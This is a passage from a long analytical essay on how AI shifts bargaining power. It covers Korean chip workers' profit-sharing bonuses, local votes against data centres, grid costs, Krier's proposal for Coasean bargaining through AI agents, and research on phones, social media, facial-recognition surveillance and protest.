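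Lane was trying to explain why European wages had not caught up with prices. Inflation was running at twice the bank's 2% target, and Koranyi reported for Reuters in June that the bank expected negotiated wages to grow by 2.6% in 2026, down from 3% the year before. Lane's main explanation was that companies were hiring few people, so workers had little chance to demand more. Weak hiring would hold wages down with or without AI, and we can't separate its effect from AI's using average wages across twenty-odd countries.

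Still, Lane's idea fits the bargaining formula, in which a better outside option for the employer lowers a worker's pay even if the employer never uses it. The worker keeps her job and does the same work, so layoff statistics would not show the change. Barr's observation that AI has displaced few workers is therefore reassuring about jobs but not about wages.

If AI weakens employees' bargaining power, pay should grow more slowly in jobs that AI could plausibly take over than in other jobs at the same companies. Humlum and Vestergaard found no such slowdown in Denmark up to 2024. On Upwork, where clients can switch to someone cheaper within minutes, Siddiq and Zhang found demand moving towards lower prices in work that AI could plausibly do, and the shift was still growing in early 2026. Any effect would probably reach employees with contracts and notice periods later than freelancers, and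 it may take longer still to reach those whose employers can't easily judge what AI could do in their place.

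## Chip workers and data-centre neighbours

AI may be making some employees easier to replace, but it has made others much harder to replace. The processors that run AI models need high-bandwidth memory, a specialised chip that sits beside them. Only three companies make it: SK hynix and Samsung Electronics in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. In 2025 and 2026, workers at the two Korean companies won bonuses worth several years' pay. People who live near planned data centres can also have bargaining power, because companies often can't build without local approval.

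### A tenth of the profit

In September 2025 SK hynix agreed with its union to put 10% of its operating profit into a bonus pool every year for a decade and to remove the cap on individual bonuses. Demand from AI companies then pushed the profit to a record. *SK hynix labor, management reach tentative agreement for 2026 wages* (Nam, 2026) reports that the company expected an operating profit of 250 trillion won for the year. That would make a pool of 25 trillion won, or roughly 700 million won (about $500,000) for each of its approximately 35,000 employees.

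SK hynix management had promised to pay bonuses in cash, but it reopened the terms within a year. In August 2026 negotiators agreed to pay 60% in company shares, and union members rejected the deal by 25 votes (Nam, *SK hynix unions reject wage deal over stock-based bonuses*, 2026). Three weeks later 57% accepted a split of half cash and half shares (Nam, *SK hynix unions agree to receive half of bonuses in cash*, 2026). The new agreement also lets the company defer up to 3% of wages when it makes a loss. Workers who objected to the change set up a new union. Some small shareholders sued the chief executive, arguing that bonuses tied to profit need their approval.

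Samsung's workers wanted bonuses like those at SK hynix. Samsung limited bonuses to half of base salary and had paid none in 2024, after its chip unit lost money in a memory-market slump. A union leader claimed that about 200 Samsung employees had left for SK hynix in four months (Gioino, 2026, *A 45,000-person labor strike at Samsung’s memory chip plants*). The union asked for 15% of operating profit and an end to the cap, and announced that about 45,000 workers would strike for 18 days from 21 May 2026.

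The two sides settled the day before. According to Jin and Kim's *Samsung workers approve pay deal, shares surge* (2026), Samsung will put 10.5% of its chip division's operating profit into a special bonus each year until 2035. Workers will receive this bonus in shares, which they can sell in three stages over two years, and will also get a cash bonus of half their annual salary. Some memory workers can expect about $416,000 for 2026. Samsung will pay the special bonus only if its annual profit passes 200 trillion won until 2028 and 100 trillion after that. Its highest annual profit before 2026 was 58.9 trillion won, so a return to earlier profit levels would end the special bonus.

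Samsung had already offered a one-off payment of roughly 13% of operating profit for 2026, so the threat of a strike may not have won the workers much more money this year. The threat did win them an uncapped ten-year formula. Removing the cap mattered more than the percentage, because a worker who can't receive more than half a year's salary gains little from a tenth of a huge profit.

### What a strike would have cost

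Chip plants run around the clock, and each wafer, a silicon disc that is cut into hundreds of chips, spends weeks passing through the machines. Stopping partway can ruin wafers that cost $20,000 each. Asia Business Daily's *"Customers Could Be Lost"... Samsung Electronics General Strike 'D-6'* reports that an 18-day strike would have disrupted production for over a month, because Samsung would have had to wind down the lines beforehand and restart them afterwards. During a one-day walkout in April, memory output fell by 18% in the affected shift, and output of chips that Samsung makes to other companies' designs fell by 58%.

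Samsung's customers had few other suppliers, and the company had already sold its whole 2026 output of the newest AI memory. According to a Korean report that Gioino cites, Samsung asked Apple to pay double for phone memory, expecting to settle for a 60% rise, and Apple agreed immediately. Samsung was earning a large rent on scarce plants, and its workers could interrupt that income.

Nobody knows how much a strike at Samsung would have cost. JPMorgan's analyst expected a little over 4 trillion won in lost revenue, and an academic estimated direct losses of 10 to 17 trillion. The Bank of Korea's worst case was 30 trillion, and the prime minister warned of 100 trillion if Samsung had to discard unfinished wafers. Tolomia (2026) reports in *South Korea's president is urging Samsung to reach a labor deal* that the union rejected the government's figures and accused officials of relying entirely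 on the company's account. The lower estimates are more believable because a court had ordered key operations to continue during a strike, so a complete halt was unlikely.

If nearly all of Samsung's expected profit of 300 trillion won comes from chips, the special bonus will cost about 30 trillion won this year. One strike would probably have cost less, but the workers could have struck again the next year, and Samsung also worried about losing staff and customers. In the bargaining formula, the possibility of moving to SK hynix raised the workers' outside option, and the threat to stop production lowered Samsung's outside option.

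The workers' share is still far from an equal split, but the owners have large costs to cover. Samsung planned to invest $73 billion in chip plants and research in 2026. Spending on that scale makes a company more vulnerable to the people who run its plants, because an idle plant costs nearly as much as a working one. Owning physical capital gave Samsung most of the profit, but it also meant that 45,000 workers acting together could stop valuable production.

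Workers at a smaller Korean supplier had much less leverage. Leeno Industrial, which makes semiconductor components, had been on strike for more than 40 days by early September 2026, and some of its main customers had moved orders to rivals in Japan and Taiwan, according to 劉 (2026), in *韓半導體廠罷工40天！輝達等客戶訂單出走 「這家台廠」意外成受惠者*. In October Micron's union in Taiwan announced a one-day strike for a bonus formula like those in Korea. Micron makes more than half of its memory in Taiwan, according to Edaily's *마이크론 대만 노조 22일 파업…"삼전닉스처럼 성과급 달라* (2026). If workers at all three memory makers win similar terms, customers will have no cheaper supplier to switch to.

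The Korean state also took part in the bargaining. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung union to press ahead with strike despite injunction, risk of fines* reports that a court set fines of 100 million won a day for each union that broke its order. Eighteen days of fines would have cost a union 1.8 billion won, or only about 40,000 won ($27) for each of the 45,000 expected strikers. The government had a stronger option in emergency arbitration, which bans a strike for 30 days and can end in a binding settlement. President Lee Jae Myung, who leads a pro-labour government, had suggested that the union's demands were excessive.

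### Who was left out

Samsung's gains went mostly to one part of the company. Employees who work on phones, televisions and home appliances get shares worth 6 million won (about $4,000), according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Performance Bonus Agreement Passed with 73.7% Approval*. That is about a hundredth of what some memory workers can expect. Workers in Samsung's other chip units also get less than memory workers, and one told Jin and Kim that the irony was "being depressed despite receiving more money".

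A small union of consumer-electronics workers asked a court to block the agreement (Sobhan, 2026, *Samsung avoids strike as workers approve massive bonus deal*). The largest union reportedly lost so many members after the talks that it no longer represented a majority of the staff (Fan, 2026, *Samsung's biggest union loses majority status after bonus talks*). On 3 December, members of another union voted by more than 96% to reject the chip bonus clause and demand new talks. They argued that they had authorised the larger union to settle only this year's pay (박, 2026, *삼성전자, 전삼노 성과급 재협상 요구 거부…"기존 합의 유효*), although two of their own negotiators had signed the agreement. These splits will make it harder for the unions to threaten a future strike.

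Contract workers have less to bargain with. They work in the same plants as the chipmakers' own staff, but subcontractors employ them and the bonus pools don't cover them. Some of them protested outside SK hynix's factory in Cheongju in April. A new law, in force since March, lets subcontractors' unions make claims directly against the main company, according to The Korea Times' *Labor unrest threatens to drag on Korea's manufacturing growth momentum* (2026). But the bonuses that made SK hynix's own staff rich are a fixed share of profit, and under guidelines the labour ministry issued in September, employers don't have to bargain over such bonuses, according to The Korea Times' *Labor ministry's new guidelines exclude profit-linked bonus demands from mandatory bargaining* (2026).

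Workers in other industries have also sought a share of profits. Hyundai's assembly workers staged a three-day partial strike in July to demand up to 30% of profit, according to The Straits Times' *Samsung’s $516,400 bonus fuels labour disputes across South Korea* (2026). They also want a veto on humanoid robots, and their union said "not a single robot can enter the factory without agreement". Nam (2026), in *Profit-linked bonuses at Samsung, SK unlikely to spread across Korean biz*, doubts that many workers will win such bonuses.

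Samsung's agreement covers about 78,000 people. Adding SK hynix's employees brings the total to around 113,000, or one Korean worker in 250. The president's policy chief, Kim Yong-beom, suggested in May that everyone else should get a "dividend" from the AI boom. Share prices fell by as much as 5% that day, before Kim explained that he meant extra tax revenue, not a new tax. The two companies' tax bill for 2026 could exceed 100 trillion won. Even if the government handed out 100 trillion won, each of Korea's 52 million people would get less than 2 million won, or about $1,300.

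### Union contracts on AI

American unions have mostly bargained over how employers may use AI. Hollywood's writers struck for 148 days in 2023. Under the contract that followed, a studio can't make writers use AI, and it can't pay them less by handing them an AI draft to rewrite. Actors won the right to refuse digital copies of themselves or be paid for them. Las Vegas hotel workers, who threatened to strike shortly before a Formula One race that year, won advance notice of new technology and $2,000 in severance pay per year of service for anyone it displaces. Dockworkers on the east and Gulf coasts walked out for three days in October 2024 and kept their ban on fully automated terminals.

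These groups could all halt an expensive operation at a bad moment for its owner. Their contracts slow replacement or make employers pay for it, but they don't oblige a studio to buy as many scripts as before. They also cover few people, since only about 6% of American private-sector employees belong to a union.

One proposed remedy is sectoral bargaining, in which a single agreement sets minimum terms for every employer in an industry. Several European countries bargain this way, and Sharon Block and Benjamin Sachs of Harvard Law School proposed it for the United States in 2020. It would help workers whose employer would lose customers to a cheaper rival if it alone raised pay. It would also cover people at companies too small to organise one by one. An AI assistant could help thousands of scattered employees find out what the agreement entitles them to.

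Employers object that companies in the same industry differ widely in what they can afford. In Korea, Hyundai's union asked for 30% of the company's 2025 net profit after a year in which operating profit fell by about 20%, and an industry official complained to The Korea Times that unions overlook such differences. A sector-wide minimum can be set low enough for weaker companies to meet, but then it captures little of the profit at the strongest ones. It also applies only within one country, so a Korean agreement covering every component maker would not have kept Leeno's customers from buying in Japan or Taiwan.

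### Towns that said no

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states decided nearly 40 local measures on data centres. *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda* (Miller, 2026) cites a count by the magazine Mother Jones in which only one result favoured the industry. In Joliet, Illinois, nearly 80% opposed letting the city council approve data centres, and margins in nearby states and townships were often as wide. But Joliet's vote was only advisory, so voters stopped fewer projects than the number of votes suggests. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) attributes the results to anger over pollution and utility bills, and notes that Black environmental groups had been fighting such projects for years.

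The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where residents voted 325 to 105 against stricter reviews of large developments. The city had already rezoned 320 acres of farmland for a multibillion-dollar data centre, which the measure would not have affected (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*). The mayor denied that the vote was a referendum on data centres.

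Local opposition was stopping projects well before these votes. The research project Data Center Watch counted $18 billion worth of American data centres blocked and $46 billion delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. These are developers' announced values, and some of the projects might have failed anyway. The sums are also small compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars the largest companies spend each year.

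Rejected projects often move. Microsoft withdrew a plan for Caledonia, Wisconsin, in October 2025 after residents objected, and said it would look for another site in the region. It has since expanded its plans in neighbouring Mount Pleasant. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex land for a project that would have used a lot of city water. The developer switched to a design that cools its machines mainly with air, which saved the water, but went ahead outside the city limits, where Tucson's residents no longer have a say over the rest of the project.

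A town is therefore usually easier to replace than a memory plant. Scarce electricity makes it harder to replace, since a developer needs a site that can get a large power connection within a year or two. Votes in many places at once also help each town, because a developer that expects the next county to say no has more reason to offer this one better terms. A union similarly helps workers whom an employer could replace one at a time.

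Some places have benefited from accepting data centres. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has more of them than anywhere else, gets nearly half of its property tax revenue from them and has cut the tax rate on homes. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay the full cost of its data centres' power and to stop asking towns for property tax breaks. A promise is weaker than a permit condition, but Microsoft would have had little reason to make it if towns had welcomed its projects.

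AI assistants could help residents understand and oppose planning applications. An application can run to hundreds of pages, and an assistant can find the noise study, explain what 55 decibels at the property line means, and list the conditions other towns have imposed. The Guardian reported in November 2025 on Objector, a British service that uses AI to look for grounds to oppose any planning application and drafts the objection for £45. Planning lawyers warned that such tools could overwhelm the officials who have to read every letter, as AI-drafted complaints may overwhelm judges. If a town has no vote on the project, the assistant improves only the objector's letter.

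### Who pays for the electricity

The dispute over electricity bills is partly about how power grids recover their costs. Most of those costs are fixed, so a big new customer that uses spare capacity lowers everyone's price by sharing them. Once the spare capacity runs out, serving the same customer requires new power stations and lines at today's prices, which can raise everyone's price.

Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found the first effect in data from 2019 to 2024. American states where electricity use grew fastest tended to have smaller price rises. In North Dakota, which had the fastest growth, inflation-adjusted prices fell, and this may be one reason Harwood's voters were less worried than others.

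The second effect has since appeared in PJM, the grid that serves more than 65 million people from New Jersey to Illinois. PJM holds auctions to pay power stations for being available. Its independent market monitor calculated that existing and expected data centres accounted for $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion bill for the year from June 2025. Their share comes to about $140 per person, although businesses pay a large part of it. Much of the expected demand came from forecasts that include some data centres nobody will build.

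In December 2024, Virginia's legislative auditors found that data centres were covering their own costs so far, but that continued growth could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's electricity bill by 2040, before inflation. The effect on bills depends on where the data centre is, how much spare capacity remains, and what regulators make it pay.

Regulators can shift the cost back to data centres. In July 2025 Ohio's utility commission ordered large new data centres in one utility's area to pay for at least 85% of the power they request for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Requests for power there then fell from 30 gigawatts to 13. Households gained from the order without negotiating. A household negotiating alone would have had nothing to withhold, since it can't refuse to share a grid with a data centre.

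### A right to quiet

Noise is easier to bargain over than a power grid because it affects fewer people. In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase discussed an English case from 1879 in which a doctor sued a confectioner whose machinery disturbed his consulting room. The doctor won, but Coase pointed out that the confectioner could still have paid him to put up with the noise if using the machinery was worth more than the quiet.

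Economists call the general result the Coase theorem. If the law is clear about who holds a right and bargaining costs nothing, people will trade until the right ends up with whoever values it most, regardless of who held it first.

Suppose that running a data centre's cooling fans at full speed all night is worth $10 million a year to its operator and costs 2,000 neighbouring households $4 million in lost sleep and lower house prices. The fans run whether the neighbours have a right to quiet or the operator has a right to make noise, because running them creates a net gain of $6 million. If the neighbours have the right, the operator must pay them at least $4 million and would pay up to $10 million. Splitting the gain equally means paying them $7 million, which leaves each side $3 million ahead. If the operator has the right, the neighbours would have to offer more than $10 million for quiet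 that is worth $4 million to them, so they put up with the noise and get nothing.

The theorem is about total gains, not fairness. The neighbours' position depends on a right they hold before negotiations begin. Once they have that right, a better negotiator can only move the payment within the range of $4 million to $10 million.

In many American counties, zoning law decides whether a company needs public approval to build a data centre. Until March 2025, companies could build one in much of Loudoun County "by right", meaning without a public vote, as long as they followed the general rules. The county board then began requiring its approval for each new project. Residents can now bargain over that approval, at least through their elected representatives.

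### Krier's bargaining agents

Coase knew that bargaining is rarely free. If reaching and enforcing an agreement in the example costs each household $3,500 in lawyers' fees and time, the total is $7 million, more than the $6 million gain, so no deal happens. If the neighbours hold the right, the fans stay off even though everyone could have been better off with them on. An AI assistant that did the work for $50 per household would cut the total to $100,000 and make the deal possible.

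Seb Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* builds a political vision on this idea. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. He argues that governments use blunt bans and taxes mainly because people can't easily find each other, state their terms and make a binding deal. In his scheme, everyone would have a personal agent that knows their preferences. A lorry's agent would see a higher price for driving down a street where a child has asthma, and would pay it or take another route. If a factory wanted to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents could immediately form a coalition and name a single price.

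One obstacle is that if every household must agree, the last holdout can demand most of the gain. Krier proposes that neighbours pool their agents in a bargaining club. Each person privately enters the least they would accept, the software makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer, and everyone gets the same payment if the deal goes through. Overstating your minimum then mostly raises the risk that the deal fails.

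This works less well when people's losses differ. Suppose that 1,900 of the households lose $1,500 each from the noise and the 100 who sleep closest to the fans lose $11,500 each. The total is still $4 million. But an equal payment has to be at least $11,500 to satisfy everyone, and paying that to all 2,000 households would cost the operator $23 million. The noise is worth only $10 million to the operator, so no deal happens, even though that is more than the households lose. The club could pay the worst-affected people more, but then everyone has a reason to claim to be one of them. To discourage exaggeration, Krier proposes a fee that rises with the price a person claims, but people with little money who really do need quiet would have to pay it too.

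The economists George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that this problem is general. When each member of a large group can veto a deal and only they know how much they would lose from it, the chance of agreement shrinks towards zero as the group grows, however good the deal is overall. Faster communication doesn't solve this, because people still have reasons to hide what they would accept. The usual solution is a majority vote. With one, the operator could pay each household $3,000, or $6 million in total, which would leave 1,900 households better off and the other 100 worse off by $8,500 each.

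Krier accepts that the starting rights matter, and calls their allocation "a constitutional choice, not a technicality". He gives the example of a poor farmer who sells pollution rights cheaply to a rich factory because he needs cash now. Krier thinks centuries of court decisions have already settled many of these rights and are the right place to start. Where the rights need to change, he wants elected governments to change them, with agents helping citizens deliberate and make their views known. He would also keep some decisions, such as those about a neighbourhood's character, out of the market and give each person an equal vote on them.

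Krier's scheme would therefore do little at first for people who hold no right today. Before 2025, even if residents of Loudoun County had had the best AI agents, the data-centre operator would still have owed them nothing. The county board changed the rule by an ordinary vote.

Krier expects inequality between people's AI agents to shrink as costs fall, and notes that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. In the meantime, he suggests that governments or charities provide basic agents, much as governments provide public defenders, or give people vouchers or computing credits. This support would be generous for voting, health care and legal matters but would not cover parking disputes. It would narrow the gap in advice, but a data-centre operator can wait a year for a deal or build in another county, while a household with a sick child and a mortgage usually can't wait or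 move.

An early trial took place in June 2026 at Edge Esmeralda, a month-long pop-up village in California. Cosmos Institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world* describes the plan, which Krier's essay partly inspired. Anyone staying more than a day could have an agent that proposed dinners, found people with shared interests and negotiated community decisions. About 150 people were to be on site at any time. The trial can show whether people trust agents to arrange things with friendly strangers, but no participant had $10 million at stake.

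Krier's bargains also need a state to enforce them. If a company agrees to a fee and doesn't pay, the neighbours have to go to court. Krier acknowledges that nobody outside the state can hold it to a bargain, so those who control it can break their promises. The economist Daron Acemoglu has called this the political Coase theorem problem. Krier hopes that public records of every deal and automated audits would make breaking promises politically damaging. They would help people see that a government had broken its word, but the government would suffer for it only if those people could still act on what they saw.

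## Protest, surveillance and a government's need for its people

When a government breaks its word, people can vote against it, sue it or protest. Protest matters most where elections and courts are weak, but it is hard to start. Police can arrest fifty people much more easily than fifty thousand, so each person wants to know how many others are coming before deciding to go. Economists call this a collective action problem. Cheap communication should ease it, as the printed Twelve Articles did for German villages in 1525. But governments can use the same technology to watch people, and buy other tools that no protester could afford.

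### Mobile phones in Africa

Much of Africa went from almost no telephones to mobile phones in about fifteen years. *Liberation Technology* (Manacorda and Tesei, 2020) combined maps of mobile signal across the continent from 1998 to 2012 with the dates and places of protests in news reports. The maps were detailed enough to compare small areas of the same country that gained signal at different times.

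Cities tend to get phone coverage early and to have more protests, so the two economists needed a cause of poor coverage that was unrelated to politics. They used lightning, which damages phone equipment and slowed the spread of coverage in stormy areas. Lightning had no connection with protests before phones arrived, so it probably affected later protests only through phone coverage.

In good economic times, phones made no difference to protest. When a country's economic growth fell by about 4 percentage points, protests per person rose by 8% to 23% more in areas with full mobile coverage than in areas with none, depending on how Manacorda and Tesei counted protests. *Liberation Technology*, their summary for Microeconomic Insights, explains why. A downturn gives people a grievance, and people with less paid work lose less by spending a day protesting. Phones then spread the news and let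 people know what others are planning, and survey answers suggest that these two uses each accounted for about half of the effect. Unemployment, which weakens people's position with employers, made them more willing to confront their governments.

The phones in this study could do little more than call and text. In *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (2021), Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya found that the next generation, 3G mobile internet, lowered approval of governments around the world, but only where governments did not censor it.

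### A social network in Russia

In December 2011 Russians protested against fraud in a parliamentary election. *Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020) examines whether VK, a Russian social network similar to Facebook, made protest more likely. It covers 625 cities, 133 of which had a protest on the first weekend after the vote.

Pavel Durov launched the social network VK in 2006, just after studying at Saint Petersburg State University, and at first approved every account personally. Most early users were his fellow students, who drew in friends and relatives in their home towns, and those towns still had more users five years later. A town that sent more students to the university in Durov's years than just before or after therefore got more VK users largely by chance. In these comparisons, 10% more VK users raised the probability of a protest by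 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19%. VK use in 2011 did not predict protests in the same cities before the network existed, so it is unlikely that Durov's classmates came from towns already prone to protest.

VK seems to have helped people who were already angry find one another. Activists set up a VK group for almost every city that had a protest and used these groups to share the practical details. Where users were split between VK and Facebook, fewer people protested, even though news of the fraud was widespread on both networks. VK did not turn people against the government. Cities with more users gave the ruling party more votes, and their residents were less likely to say, a few weeks before the election, that they were ready to protest.

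The government had not expected the protests and had no time to prepare. In a later summary, Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2023), in *Social media and protest participation*, warn that a government that sees the danger can censor or manipulate the network, so the result may not hold elsewhere. (They also corrected mistakes in two of their control variables, which did not change the findings.)

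The Russian government adapted. It made some concessions, including a return to elected regional governors, but did not rerun the election. In June 2012 it raised the maximum fine for taking part in an unauthorised protest to 300,000 roubles, roughly the average annual wage. Durov had refused the security service's request to close opposition groups, but he sold his stake in VK and lost control of it in 2014. Companies linked to the state gas producer Gazprom took it over in 2021.

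### Facial recognition in China

Police in China responded to unrest by buying AI. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched 9,267 news reports of local unrest from 2014 to 2020 with government purchasing records. About a quarter of the reports were of protests, and the rest were of public demands or threats, such as boycott threats. The purchasing records included about 28,000 contracts between police or other security agencies and facial-recognition companies. In one 2018 contract, a police department in the north-east bought a system meant to cover at least 30 million people.

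When unrest in a prefecture (a unit between a province and a county) was one standard deviation above normal, its security agencies bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial recognition in the next quarter. Based on the study's averages, that is roughly 0.7 more contracts than the typical 1.7. The agencies also bought more high-resolution cameras.

It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because the police buy most where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues addressed this by using the weather. On days when people were protesting somewhere in China, local conditions such as rain and thunder affected whether unrest also broke out in a given place. The weather had less effect where the police had already bought more AI. One standard deviation more AI reduced the effect by a quarter, and the same increase in both AI and cameras halved it. Cameras alone did not reduce it,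 and neither did facial recognition bought by public bodies such as hospitals and schools. This suggests that the reduction came from the police's use of AI, and not just from better-run places buying more technology.

The estimate is a quarter, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about half. Press censorship could also hide some unrest, though Beraja and colleagues found similar results for protests and for less sensitive events. They do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. The data stop around 2020, before language models could read and summarise what people write.

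The purchases also improved the technology. Two years after a company's first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, it had produced about 49% more software than it otherwise would have, including products for shops and other private customers. It was also about three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and Yuchtman (2025) report in *Generalized Disruption* that autocracies and weak democracies import Chinese surveillance AI in years when they have unrest. Police purchases prompted by unrest in China may therefore have helped fund the systems that identify protesters in other countries.

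### What the two sides' tools cost

The Russian and Chinese studies cover different countries and measure different things, so one result can't be subtracted from the other. But they show how differently the two kinds of tool work. VK was free, but it increased protest only in cities where enough people already used it. Facial recognition is expensive, but one police chief can decide to buy it, and it then works on people without their consent. It also makes protest more dangerous for each person who attends. A message that 5,000 others are coming is less reassuring if the police can identify all of them afterwards.

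Protesters may own their phones, but a government can pressure or replace the owners of the networks that connect them, as happened at VK. It can also censor selectively. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts tested Chinese censorship by posting messages of their own, and reported in *Reverse-Engineering Censorship in China* (2014) that censors mostly left criticism of the government alone and removed posts about events that might bring people together. If VK contributed to protest more by helping people coordinate than by informing them, removing posts about such events would be an effective way to limit protest.

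But governments can still miscalculate. In September 2025 Nepal blocked 26 social media platforms, and young people already angry about corruption filled the streets within days. Police killed 19 people on the first day of the protests, and the prime minister resigned on the second. Protesters then debated a successor on the chat platform Discord, and the former chief justice they favoured became interim prime minister. Nepal's police had nothing like the Chinese system, which would make a revolt of this kind harder to organise.

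In democracies, voters can limit what the police buy. San Francisco banned police use of facial recognition in 2019, but in 2024 its voters gave the police more freedom to use cameras and drones. According to Beraja and Yuchtman, the effect of such technology on people's welfare depends on the aims of those who control the state.

### AI assistants on both sides

There are no studies of AI assistants and protest comparable to those of phones and VK. An assistant can help an organiser draft and translate a leaflet, find out whether a march needs a permit and answer volunteers' questions at any hour. In their essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine expect AI to make many parts of a political campaign cheaper. They add that this would favour richer candidates if expensive AI is much better than cheap AI.

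Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent more than 30,000 emails to American state legislators, some written by students and some by an early language model. In *The Potential Impact of Emerging Technologies on Democratic Representation* (2023), they report that legislators answered the AI's letters almost as often as the students', with a gap of less than two percentage points. This helps people who write badly, but only until legislators realise that one person may have produced a thousand letters in an afternoon. They may then give letters less weight, as employers on Freelancer.com did with tailored proposals. A march would keep its value as evidence of what people want, because a thousand marchers still have to turn up.

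AI companies restrict some political uses of their assistants. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit political campaigning and lobbying, though ChatGPT readily helps individuals write to their representatives. Anthropic also had a broad ban until September 2025, when it narrowed the ban to uses that are deceptive, disrupt elections or target particular voters. In China, rules in force since August 2023 forbid public AI services from producing content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, so a Chinese assistant is unlikely to help with a protest.

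The same models make surveillance cheaper. The East German secret police employed about 91,000 people, or one for every 180 residents, and still could not read everything. A language model can read every post in a city and pick out the ones that mention a meeting place. In February 2025 OpenAI said it had banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to help with the code and sales material for a tool that monitored social media for posts about protests in Western countries. The users said they passed the results to Chinese security services. OpenAI thought the tool itself probably ran on Llama, Meta's open-weight model, which OpenAI could not switch off.

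Developers can also refuse some of their own government's uses of AI. In February 2026 Anthropic would not let the US Defense Department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the department responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk. A refusal may delay such uses, but a government does not need that developer's consent if it can find another supplier or run an open model on its own computers.

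### Why elites gave up power

Governments can respond to protest with concessions as well as suppression. In the nineteenth century, many responded to unrest by giving more people the vote, which led to higher taxes on the rich. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) ask in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* why an elite would do this when it could have made a one-off payment.

Their answer is that the poor would not believe a promise of future payments. Suppose a poor family earns 10 a year, the elite can afford to give it at most another 10, and a revolution would leave it with 15 after the damage. A revolt is possible only in years when hardship or a lost war makes it easier. If that is one year in ten, an elite that pays only in those years will give the family about 1 a year on average. Its income would then average 11, so it is better off revolting when it has the chance. The vote lets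 the poor set taxes every year, which raises the family's income to 20 and prevents the revolt. But if a revolt is possible in six years out of ten, the payments raise the family's average income to 16, and the elite can keep its monopoly on power.

This explains why Germany, which had Europe's strongest socialist party, got a welfare state early but no real democracy until 1919, while Britain extended the vote. When Earl Grey, the prime minister, introduced electoral reform in 1831, he said its aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Parliament had little interest in further reform in the 1850s, but a sharp economic downturn and riots in Hyde Park preceded the Reform Act of 1867, which nearly doubled the electorate to 2.5 million.

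In *Workers of the World, Unite!*, Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen tested the theory on Europe from 1820 to 1938, using revolutions in neighbouring countries to measure how frightened an elite would be. They found strong support. However, Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* points out that many large demonstrations led to no obvious reform.

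In the example, police AI matters because it lowers the 15 that a family could expect from a revolt. If surveillance reduced that to 9, less than the family already earns, the elite would have no reason to offer money or votes. Assistants that made it easier to organise at any time would make a revolt possible in more years. That alone would bring the poor regular payments rather than the vote.

### Workers, taxpayers and soldiers

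Besides fear of revolt, another explanation for democracy is that governments needed their people to work, pay taxes and fight. Aidt and Jensen also found some evidence that wars led to wider voting rights. Swedish campaigners demanded "one man, one vote, one rifle". The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting 18-year-olds to fight in Vietnam.

The spread of schooling fits this explanation better than Acemoglu and Robinson's. In *The Non-Democratic Roots of Mass Education* (2021), Agustina Paglayan studied 109 countries and found that in three-quarters of those that became democracies, most people had access to primary school beforehand. Undemocratic rulers had built the schools for purposes that included training workers and teaching loyalty.

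Drago and Laine think AI could remove a government's need for its people. They argue that most people's power comes mainly from the usefulness of their work, and that governments have invested in freedom, education and prosperity partly because this made their countries stronger. If AI did the work, a government could get its revenue by taxing AI companies and would no longer have a financial reason to educate its citizens. They call this the intelligence curse, after the "resource curse" that afflicts many countries with oil. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about taxes in *Gradual Disempowerment*, and add that AI could also replace the people who staff the police, the army and the courts.

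Governments still rely heavily on their people's work for revenue. In the rich countries of the OECD, income tax and social security contributions bring in about half of all tax revenue, while taxes on company profits bring in about 12%. But oil-rich states show what can happen when a government doesn't rely on its people's work.

Oil states have treated their people very differently. *Position* (2026), which proposes taxing AI use before governments lose interest in their citizens, wrongly says that most people in states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Equatorial Guinea had about as much resource income per person as Oman between 1995 and 2014, yet it lost 109 infants per thousand in 2010. Its oil came later, which explains part of the gap.

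Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare oil-rich countries in *From Rents to Welfare* (2023) and conclude that rulers spend on their people when a rebel movement threatens to overthrow them. Oman's sultan, facing a communist-backed rebellion in the 1970s, paid for clinics and schools even though he didn't need his people's taxes. This supports Acemoglu and Robinson's view more than Drago and Laine's. But the spending depended on a threat that surveillance could now make much weaker.

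### Norway

Norway, with its large oil fund, generous public services and secure democracy, is the usual counterexample. UCLA Luskin's *Can Norway Keep Its Democratic Edge Amid Rising Inequality?* reports that the government's accountability to voters was still very high before the 2025 election. Drago and Laine accept the example, and describe their best case as a richer, more unequal Norway where people live well but can no longer change their position much.

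Norway had been a democracy for decades before it found oil in 1969. Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* adds that the United States and Canada also stayed democratic while growing rich on natural resources, and that oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela. These examples suggest that strong institutions can survive resource wealth. But Norway's government still needs its workers, because its oil fund covers only about a quarter of the budget and taxes pay for most of the rest. No democracy has yet had to survive without needing most of its people to work, so Norway is weaker evidence than it first appears that democracy would last in those conditions.

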